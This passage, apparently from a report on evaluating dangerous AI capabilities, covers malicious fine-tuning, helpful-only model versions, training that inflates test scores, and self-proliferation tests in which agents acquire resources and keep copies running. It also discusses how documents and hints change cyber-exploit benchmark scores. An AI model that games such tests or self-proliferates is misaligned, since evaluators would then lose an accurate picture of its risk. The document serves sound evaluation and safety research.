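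TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss, because gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the rival models even before malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had experts write the test from protocols they had used and that aren't available online, so neither gpt-oss nor its rivals could have memorised the answers. But the test has only 52 questions, so a score of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. A difference in tools could also explain part of the lead.

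The models available for comparison also changed during the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology, tested the fine-tuned copy for OpenAI and found it 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that analysis, but OpenAI found in its own follow-up that they were competitive with the fine-tuned copy. Wallace and colleagues warn that judging each release only against existing models could let open-weight models reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps. Developers therefore also need to compare their models with a fixed threshold.

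### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the method before running the final experiments. METR received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, which excluded slower work such as collecting a large new set of expert demonstrations.

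In October 2025, METR published an account of the 17 recommendations it had made to OpenAI. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's table shows eight, probably because METR counted one of the nine as only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional tests. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and acted on 11.

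METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed, which was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't reveal them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned copy scored below experts on protocol debugging, but not how much higher it would have had to score to change OpenAI's decision. A 5-point elicitation gap wouldn't matter if the threshold was 15 points above the measured score, but it would matter if the threshold was only 3 points above.

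METR's review was also not fully independent, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the approval process led it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft but didn't change its conclusions.

One outside recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to test what attackers could do with two models, using a closed model for most of a task and an open one wherever the closed model refuses. OpenAI argued that closed models rarely refuse the harmless tasks in its tests, so the experiment would show little about real misuse. That may be right about the tests, but it leaves the worst case for combined models unmeasured.

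### Practising for the test

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss passed it, OpenAI might have had to treat the model as High. METR therefore asked OpenAI to train on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with errors inserted by o3.

This kind of practice can improve elicitation. Each ProtocolQA question describes a faulty protocol and the result of following it, then asks how to fix it. A model might know the biology but not be used to checking each step against a failed result. An attacker would want a model with this skill, so training the model to use its knowledge this way makes the test more realistic.

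Training data that is too similar to the test can raise a model's score without improving its skill. The same protocol and error may appear in both the training data and the test. Inserted errors may also have a recognisable style. If the faulty step usually contains an unusual number, a model can learn to look for unusual numbers without understanding the protocol. Even test questions the model has never seen would then be easier than real laboratory problems.

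A second test of the same skill, built in a different way, can help the evaluator detect whether practice improved the skill in general or mostly the score on the first test. Suppose practice raises the ProtocolQA score from 30% to 45%. If the TroubleshootingBench score rises from 25% to 35%, the model has probably become better at debugging protocols in general. If TroubleshootingBench stays at 25%, most of the gain is probably specific to ProtocolQA.

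How much it matters that the training resembled the test depends on the result. Such training usually makes a model look more capable, so if the model still fails, the developer has a stronger argument that it lacks the ability. gpt-oss stayed below the expert baselines on both protocol tests even after close practice. If it had passed ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have needed TroubleshootingBench to judge whether the result reflected real ability.

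Training on material that closely resembles a test can also make the test less useful for later models. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench appear again in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. If a developer adds practice data made for one model's safety tests to the next model's ordinary training, part of the rise in the next model's score will come from that data, and the two scores will no longer be comparable.

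### Testing closed models

Testing with malicious fine-tuning makes most sense when the developer will publish the model's parameters. Customers of a closed model normally can't retrain it freely, so its developer may reasonably assume less training in the worst case. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, without further training, to estimate how much help with biology someone could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. That estimate wouldn't cover someone who stole o3's parameters and could then train it as thoroughly as OpenAI trained gpt-oss.

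Outside testers have continued to use helpful-only versions. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided one alongside the version it planned to launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scored 68% on a test of rare biological expertise, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

Without a helpful-only version, the tester has to correct for refusals in some other way. In another pre-release test, SecureBio compared a new model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some datasets. SecureBio corrected for this by scoring only the questions that each model answered.

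This correction can overstate a model's ability if the questions the model refuses are the hardest ones. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 32% and its corrected score is 80%. If it would have got only half of the refused questions right, its true score is 62%. With a helpful-only version, the tester can score the answers to those 60 questions directly.

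The number of attempts can matter just as much. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in its FrontierCyber set and 7 of 11 longer scenarios. The model also solved all 22 medium and hard tasks in a third set "at least once", a result that depends on how many attempts it had. For its capture-the-flag tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI disclosed that it ran each challenge 16 times and used those runs to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. This lets another tester repeat the measurement with the same number of attempts.

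## How much do reference documents raise a score?

The browser that helped gpt-oss in biology changed only what the model could read before it answered, not its parameters. A manual pasted into the prompt does the same. Depending on the task, documents have raised scores by more than 50 percentage points, barely changed them, or lowered them.

### What the model still has to do

In a closed-book test, the model has to recall the facts it needs and apply them. In an open-book test, it can read the facts but may have to find them first. How much searching it has to do depends on how the evaluator supplies the material.

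| What the evaluator supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall the facts and apply them |
| The one relevant passage, in the prompt | Apply the passage |
| A whole document, in the prompt | Select the passage and apply it |
| A searchable collection | Search for the document, select the passage and apply it |
| Open web access | Search a far larger collection, judge which pages to trust, select the passage and apply it |

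Suppose a model knows nothing about a piece of software. It finds the right manual in 80% of its searches, picks the right passage from 75% of the manuals it opens, and applies the passage correctly half the time. If these steps are independent, its success rate with a search tool is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30%. If the evaluator pastes the manual into the prompt, the rate rises to 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, and if the evaluator pastes in only the right passage, it rises to 50%. "Open-book" could describe any of these scores, so a report has to state what material the model had and how the model got it.

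An evaluator who picks out the passage has already done the searching for the model, so the passage works much like a hint. Testing with it is useful for finding out why a model fails but is a poor measure of what the model can do by itself.

Web access is the hardest to control. Pages change between tests, and some may contain the answers, which is why OpenAI blocked certain sites when it tested gpt-oss. A model may also not use the browser it is given, and OpenAI's cyber copy of gpt-oss usually didn't. A saved collection of pages gives every model the same material and lets the evaluator remove the answers beforehand, but it may leave out something a determined person would find.

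### Translating from a grammar book

Translation makes a good experiment because researchers can choose a language that models have almost certainly not learned. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* used Kalamang, a newly documented language. Tanzer and colleagues gave models a 500-page grammar and some extra translated sentences, then asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that a model could learn to do this from the book.

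A grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations, and the original experiment didn't separate the two. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into the explanations, which made up about 80% of the text, and the translated examples. They also combined the original test sets, which had 50 short, easy sentences for each direction, into one set of 100.

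The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could read the entire book at once. The scores use chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches the words and letter sequences of a reference translation. Length is in tokens, here roughly words and punctuation marks.

| Material in the prompt | Length | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
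|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples retrieved for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Book's example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

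The whole book roughly tripled the score in both directions, but for translation into English, the book's examples alone scored slightly higher. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues almost closed that gap by laying out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each, which raised the score to 33.7.

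The explanations alone still doubled the score, but this may be because they contain Kalamang words, not because the model learned grammar from them. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond this. The model seems to have used the grammar mainly as a source of translated words and phrases.

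Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller translation model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English. A score of 34 into Kalamang therefore doesn't require a model that can read a grammar and follow its rules.

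Aycock and colleagues tested whether the explanations were more useful for a task that depends on grammar, by having Gemini label the meaning of each part of a Kalamang word. It got 45.4% right with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The best result, 46.1%, came from keeping the examples and replacing the explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, for Kalamang and English. That suggests the model could use grammar presented in this form, but a gain of 0.7 points over the examples alone is weak evidence.

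Later work has found similar limits. The review *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a follow-up study of 16 languages. With a dictionary and a full grammar, translations into English were "almost usable" for some of the languages, with scores between 25 and 55. The review adds that other researchers have since questioned whether models understand the grammars. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites findings that models have trouble finding the right rule in a grammar and applying complex rules.

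When adding a document raises a model's score, the increase doesn't show which part helped. A laboratory manual may help because the model follows the manual's reasoning, or because one table lists the reagent that answers the question. To find out which, the evaluator can remove the table and run the test again.

### Cyber tests that vary the information

Public reports describe many software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit, before every user has installed the fix. Evaluators can therefore test a model on the same flaw with and without its description. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 real vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts when it had the descriptions, and only one when it didn't. The nine other models tested failed on all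 15 even with the descriptions.

Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but finding them may not have been the only obstacle. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. At the rate it achieved with descriptions, it would have exploited about four, though 15 cases are too few to be sure of this difference. The descriptions may also have given useful detail about each flaw or confirmed that the model was pursuing the right one.

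Newer benchmarks supply information in steps. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent, a model working in a scaffold, has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has four levels:

- Level 0 gives the agent only the program's code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
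- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed.
- Level 3 adds the developers' fix and the corrected code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and Wang and colleagues report that the information in levels 2 and 3 raised its success rate much further. In practice, level 1 resembles working from a public report, and level 3 resembles studying a published fix before all users have installed it.

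The level 0 score is easy to misread because an agent gets credit only for finding the flaw that the benchmark selected, even if it finds a different one. When Wang and colleagues gave agents the current code of 431 projects and let them look for any flaw, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. A model with a very low level 0 score can still find new flaws if it has enough software to search.

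Memory could also affect the comparison between levels, because a description might help the model recall a flaw from its training data. Of the 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced 5 at level 0 and 8 at level 1. The description added about 2 percentage points on these newer cases, compared with about 6 on the whole set. The counts are too small to establish that these gains differ, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of memory at level 1.

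*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. An agent may get no information, the general type of weakness, the type plus the title of the original report, or the full report. The table shows results with no information and with the full report, allowing up to three attempts per task.

| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
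| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom scaffold with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |

The ranking of agents changes with the information they receive. Codex CLI with o3 was the best agent without a report but only fourth with one. GPT-4.1 went from no successes to 55%, so a test without information would not have shown what it could do with a published report. The report doesn't account for the entire difference, though. With no information, the agent could exploit any of the recorded flaws in a system, while with the full report it had to exploit a particular one but also received a program that checked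 whether it had succeeded.

Giving the agents even just the name of the weakness type raised the total reward value of the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 types, so someone without this information could have an agent try each type in turn. Anyone who can pay for more attempts can therefore get some of the information that an evaluator withholds.

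Information can also make almost no difference. On CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, the best agents of early 2025 scored between 8 and 10% without a description of the flaw and between 7 and 12.5% with one, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Those agents probably lacked the skill to exploit the flaws even when they knew what to look for. Grading affected the scores far more than the descriptions did. An audit estimated that fixing the benchmark's faults lowered a score on one measure from about 57.5% to about 12.5%.

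Scores on defensive tasks also depend on what the evaluator supplies. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) had agents find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. A separate version of the test gives agents a crash log and the input that triggers the flaw, so they only have to write the repair. Agents were good at writing repairs but had difficulty finding and demonstrating the flaws, which lowered their scores on the full task.

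### How newer models score with the same information

Scores at a fixed level of information have risen quickly. In the original CyberGym tests, the best level 1 score on the full set was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 later reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks. A summary of Anthropic's own figures, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, all with one attempt per task. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the Mythos results when Anthropic published them in April 2026.

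The models also ran in different scaffolds, so not all of the improvement comes from the models. Still, a developer that relied on a 2025 score at level 1 would now badly underestimate what someone could do with a short public description. As scores with full information approach 100%, the levels with less information become more useful for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues expected the same of BountyBench.

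Source code is another document that an evaluator can supply or withhold. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer with access to the source code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports scores on tests that start from known vulnerabilities. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 30.3%.

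OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen some of these older vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version of ExploitBench from flaws at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. These large drops may have occurred because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, or because the models remembered material about the older ones. If they did remember it, they had information that the evaluator didn't know about. Testing on recent flaws reduces this problem and shows more clearly how much the supplied description contributes.

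### Why a closed-book score can't bound the risk

A developer might try to make a model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

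The filtering worked well in closed-book tests. When the models had to judge each answer without comparing it to the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer, and they resisted relearning the missing knowledge even during further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues then made an open-book test by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without it but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still use knowledge they were given even though they lacked it themselves.

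If people can get the relevant documents, a low closed-book score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. It shows that the model doesn't reliably recall certain facts, but not what the model can do after reading them. Two models that both score 25% on a four-option test, the score expected from guessing, might score 30% and 90% with the same paper in the prompt. A developer who wants to argue that a model can't help with a task has to give it the documents an attacker could obtain and show that it still fails.

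However, the open-book test was deliberately easy. Each model received the right abstract, so it didn't have to search, and the questions required little beyond reading. Good results don't show that a small model could turn a full research paper into a working laboratory procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also note that people who can search for the information may not need the model to find it. The open-book score measures how well the model performs with the documents, which is different from uplift.

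A closed-book test is more informative when the important knowledge isn't written down or when few people can get the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company offering a closed model could train it without the sensitive material and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that material. The company can't restrict access this way for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can add whatever documents they have.

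Safeguards can also lower an open-book score. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the method behind the stronger password locks, to the filtered models, the models resisted answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. This resistance disappeared in all of the models after further training on the subject. A model with such a safeguard may therefore fail an open-book test but still be able to use the document, so the evaluator should also test a version without the safeguard.

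### When more documents lower the score

A longer prompt gives the model more chances to choose the wrong passage. The model may use a section that resembles the question but describes a different case, or it may overlook the right section. In agent tasks, long documents can also take up space needed for the agent's record of its own work. Wang and colleagues saw CyberGym agents fail after printing very large files that overwhelmed their context, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

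*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) isolates part of this problem with invented languages. The prompt contains a complete formal grammar for translating each sentence, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the languages. Accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences got longer. The most common errors were choosing the wrong words from the supplied vocabulary, making up new ones and leaving words untranslated. The larger grammars contained no irrelevant text, so a document can become harder to use simply because it covers more.

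A reference document can even lower a model's score. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on Guarani, a South American language it could already translate to some extent. Without any material, it scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani and 41.3 when translating from it. With a whole Guarani grammar book in the prompt, the scores fell to 22.2 and 38.7. With only the book's example sentences, they were 25.8 and 41.8, so the book's explanations seem to have caused most of the drop.

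Length alone may not have been the cause, since Aycock and colleagues found no significant relationship between length and score among the Kalamang prompts drawn from the book. They suggest that relevant examples are harder to find when more of the surrounding text is useless. This would explain why 800 tokens of retrieved examples beat the 99,600-token book for translation into Kalamang, though they did not beat it for translation from Kalamang.

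Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts, according to their developers' measurements. OpenAI tested this by giving models prompts with eight similar items and asking for a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but 73.8% on texts of up to a million. Astra scored 100% and 96.3% at the same lengths. Overlooking a passage may therefore now be a minor problem for the strongest model. But the test doesn't require models to apply what they find, and applying it was a large part of the difficulty in the translation experiments.

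The largest collection of documents may not produce the highest score, so evaluators should try a few retrieved passages, one complete document and the full collection on the development set, then use whichever scores highest for the final measurement. If the score falls when they add documents, they can pad the prompt with unrelated text to test whether length is the cause, as they can with long lists of examples.

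### Missing knowledge or missing skill?

Total scores with and without documents don't show which questions had different results. In the invented test on software faults, the model got 31 of 100 questions right alone and 58 with the manual. The company can learn more by comparing the two results for each question.

| | Right with the manual | Wrong with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 27 | 4 |
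| **Wrong without it** | 31 | 38 |

The model probably lacked some knowledge on the 31 questions that it got right only with the manual. The company should compare these questions with the manual. Suppose 22 of the fixes appear in the manual word for word. The model only had to find and copy those, but it must have worked out the other 9 from more general information, which is better evidence of skill.

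Some of these changes will be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. If the manual never misled the model, all 4 changes from right to wrong were chance, and about 4 of the 31 improvements probably were too. Repeating both runs several times gives a better estimate of how many changes are due to chance.

The company can also calculate the uncertainty in the overall gain. If b questions improve, c get worse and the test has n questions in total, the standard error of the difference is

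SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(35 − 27²/100) / 100, or about 5.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 27-point gain is roughly 17 to 37 points. Treating the runs as if they had used different questions would give a standard error of 6.8 points.

On the 38 questions that the model got wrong both times, it may have missed the right passage in the manual, or found it and been unable to use it. To tell which, someone who knows the answers can give the model only the relevant passage for each question. If it now gets 14 of the 38 right, its difficulty with those was finding the information. On the other 24 it probably lacks the skill, provided the passages contain every product-specific fact it needs. The company can check that they do by asking an engineer who has never used the software to answer the same questions from the same passages.

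The model's score of 31 without the manual is below the company's threshold of 50, but that is no reassurance if attackers can download the manual. The company would have a much better argument that a model can't do the task if it scored 31 alone, 33 with the manual and 35 with the exact passages. Even then, the model might have a latent skill that fine-tuning could bring out. To check, the company could fine-tune the model on questions about a different product, each paired with the relevant pages of that product's manual, and then repeat the test. If the score with the original manual rises from 33 to 55 while the score without it stays near 31, the model has become better at using manuals without learning more about the software being tested.

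## How much is a hint or a partial solution worth?

In the invented test on software faults, the model still got 24 questions wrong when it had the exact passages from the manual. It scores zero on each of these, however close it came to finding the fault. To find out how close the model came, the company can add help in steps. For example, the company might name the file that contains the fault, then the function, then supply half of the repair, and record the first hint at which the model succeeds. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that the model can't learn from its earlier failures.

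If the model needs only the file name on 18 of the 24 questions, a slightly better model could probably solve those alone. If it needs half of the repair, it is further from solving them alone. A test that records only success or failure does not show how close a failing model is to passing. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, proposes measuring how much help a model needs and plotting that amount over time to predict when it will pass unaided.

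A single hint can greatly improve even a recent model's performance. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task, an agent has to buy parts and have them made into lamps. The hint says where to buy the parts, who can wire them, and that phone stands work well but are scarce. An earlier agent had to discover much of this itself in the real world. With the hint, the Sol model's average rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The test used only five random seeds, but the 95% interval with the hint starts at 7.4 lamps, well above the 2.6 at which the interval without it ends.

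The hint mattered most for the stands. Without it, the agent rejected folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part rather than with its budget. The hint made up for a mistake in judgement as well as missing facts.

### Milestones and an expert's choices

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a more systematic way to give partial help. It applies the method to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running. The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of these tests, has ten tasks, including setting up an email account and building a product.

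The evaluator first lets the agent attempt the whole task. If it never succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into milestones, intermediate results that the agent has to reach in order. The agent then gets ten runs at each milestone, starting as if it had already reached the ones before. If all ten fail, an expert helps:

1. The model proposes 16 possible actions instead of one.
2. The evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gives to each.
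3. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that should make progress.
4. The agent carries out that action, and the process repeats.

The expert only chooses among 16 actions proposed by the model. This is more limited help than a written hint, which can contain something the model would never have thought of. The expert also can't help if none of the 16 actions is any good. In that case, according to Phuong, a person can solve the task and the evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to that solution. This may badly underestimate a model that would have solved the task in another way.

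### Counting help in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the model proposes eight actions, nothing indicates which is best, and an expert chooses one. Three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of the eight, so the expert's choice supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Five such choices supply at most 15 bits. Someone who picked at random would match all five choices about once in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tries.

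Phuong and her co-authors used a different count, because their list is ranked. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the cost of choosing the action in position i as

bits = log₂(i(i + 1))

The first action on the list takes 1 bit to specify, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the eighth 6.2. The formula assumes that the right action is in position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities sum to 1 over an infinite list. A less expected choice takes more bits to specify, as in excess description length, which measures what a model learns from training data.

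Under this formula, a choice among eight actions can cost more than 3 bits, because low positions are expensive and high ones are cheap. Five choices cost between 5 and about 31 bits. If the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 8, the total is

1 + 1 + 3.6 + 1 + 6.2 = 12.8 bits

The evaluator estimates the agent's chance of succeeding alone as 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. Here that is 1 in 6,912, or about 0.014%.

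### Results for early models

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), found that agents using the Pro and Ultra versions weren't close to succeeding on most self-proliferation tasks. One task was to implement a research paper. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts that both models failed all ten runs at each of the task's four milestones, and that Phuong and her co-authors put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700.

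Google also applied the method to an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), this model reached more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but couldn't complete even the easiest whole task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. Whole-task results alone would not have shown that progress.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. They also depended on how hard the testers tried. Phuong said in July 2024 that a few weeks of work on elicitation had improved results on Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests by roughly another 30%.

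### What the bits leave out

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten programming, maths and logic tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o could sometimes complete alone, so they could compare each estimate with the agent's success rate in 100 full runs. The estimates from expert bits were too low on all ten tasks and were only weakly related to the actual rates. On a task about quantities of freon, the agent succeeded in 91% of runs, but the estimate was 0.2%.

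The simplest task shows why. The agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on for eight steps, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Choosing the top-ranked action counts as 1 bit, even when that action is right. Eight such choices give an estimated success rate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which matches the reported estimate.

Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator could make any easy task look hard by adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each added step contributes at least 1 bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. An easy task with many steps can therefore have the same total number of bits as a hard task with few steps, so no formula could convert bits into the right success rate for both.

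Bits also differ in value within a task. One 3-bit choice might get the agent past the only difficult step, while another might save it from a typing error it would soon have corrected. Reporting only the total hides this difference, so evaluators should also list the steps at which the expert had to choose an option far down the ranking.

The count doesn't measure the expert's skill either. Recognising that the eighth action is the right one counts as 6.2 bits whether it takes years of experience or only common sense. If it does take experience, an attacker without it couldn't supply the same help. To see how much depends on skill, the evaluator can have a less experienced person make the choices and check whether the agent still succeeds.

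The totals are more useful for comparing two models on the same task with the same expert. If last year's model needed 40 bits and this year's needs 12, the new one is probably closer to succeeding alone. The evaluator should still check that both models take steps of similar size, because a model that writes ten commands in one action gives the expert fewer choices to make.

### Guided subtasks in Cybench

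An evaluator can also guide a model with a series of questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) contains 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, each divided into subtasks. In unguided mode, the agent receives only the challenge. In subtask mode, it answers one question after another, and the last answer is the hidden text, or flag.

This produces three scores. The unguided score is the share of challenges the agent solves alone. The subtask-guided score is the share in which it finds the flag after receiving the earlier questions. The subtask score gives partial credit for each question answered correctly. The table shows results with one attempt per challenge.

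| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

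Which model ranks first depends on the score used. GPT-4o leads with guidance, while o1-preview leads on partial credit with 46.8% but solves only 10% of the challenges, with or without guidance. Reporting 46.8% as o1-preview's success rate would overstate what it could do alone by a factor of almost five.

The questions give away part of the solution. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the second question asks which file contains a weakness, and the third names that file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the others right, so its subtask score was 4/5. It still got full marks on the guided score, because only the last question counts towards it. In unguided mode, GPT-4o would not have been told the correct file.

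The limit on actions also differed between modes. The agent could take 15 actions in unguided mode and 5 per question in subtask mode, so a challenge with five questions allowed 25. Some of the gain from guidance could therefore come from the extra actions. The limit of 5 actions on the final question could also have held an agent back, which may be one reason guidance didn't always help. Chance may be another, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop from 17.5% to 15.0% is a difference of one challenge.

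Guidance did reveal some ability that did not show up in the unguided runs. No unguided agent solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o with guidance solved one that had taken 52 minutes. Given three attempts and a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes.

Giving a model a plan is a form of help, even if the plan contains no answers. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) defines dividing a task into subtasks as useful when the product of the subtask success rates exceeds the success rate on the whole task. This can happen because an agent working on one subtask has less to keep track of. If the evaluator wrote the plan, success on the subtasks doesn't show that the model could have planned the task itself.

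Recent models are much stronger at this kind of work, as the steep rise in CyberGym scores shows. Newer Cybench scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because testers have changed the rules. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, uses 39 of the challenges, lets the agent submit three answers to each and averages the results of three runs. As models begin to solve most challenges alone, testing them with guidance reveals less additional ability.

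### Starting midway through a task

If an agent always fails at step two of a ten-step task, full runs provide no evidence about the last eight. The evaluator can complete the first two steps and start the agent at the third. In a simulated attack, an agent that can't get into a network might do very well once inside. That matters if an attacker could get in some other way and then hand over to the agent.

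Starting midway also makes rare successes easier to measure. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent gets through each one 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task in 0.1% of runs. A hundred full runs would contain no success about 90% of the time. A hundred runs started at each stage would contain about ten successes per stage, and multiplying the three success rates would estimate the completion rate with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the hundred full runs.

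Success on every part still doesn't establish success on the whole. If an agent passes each of five independent steps 80% of the time, its chance of passing all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

The model would fail two-thirds of its full runs despite doing well on every part. The 33% estimate is also less certain than the five 80% rates behind it. If each rate comes from ten runs, the estimate's standard error is about 12 percentage points.

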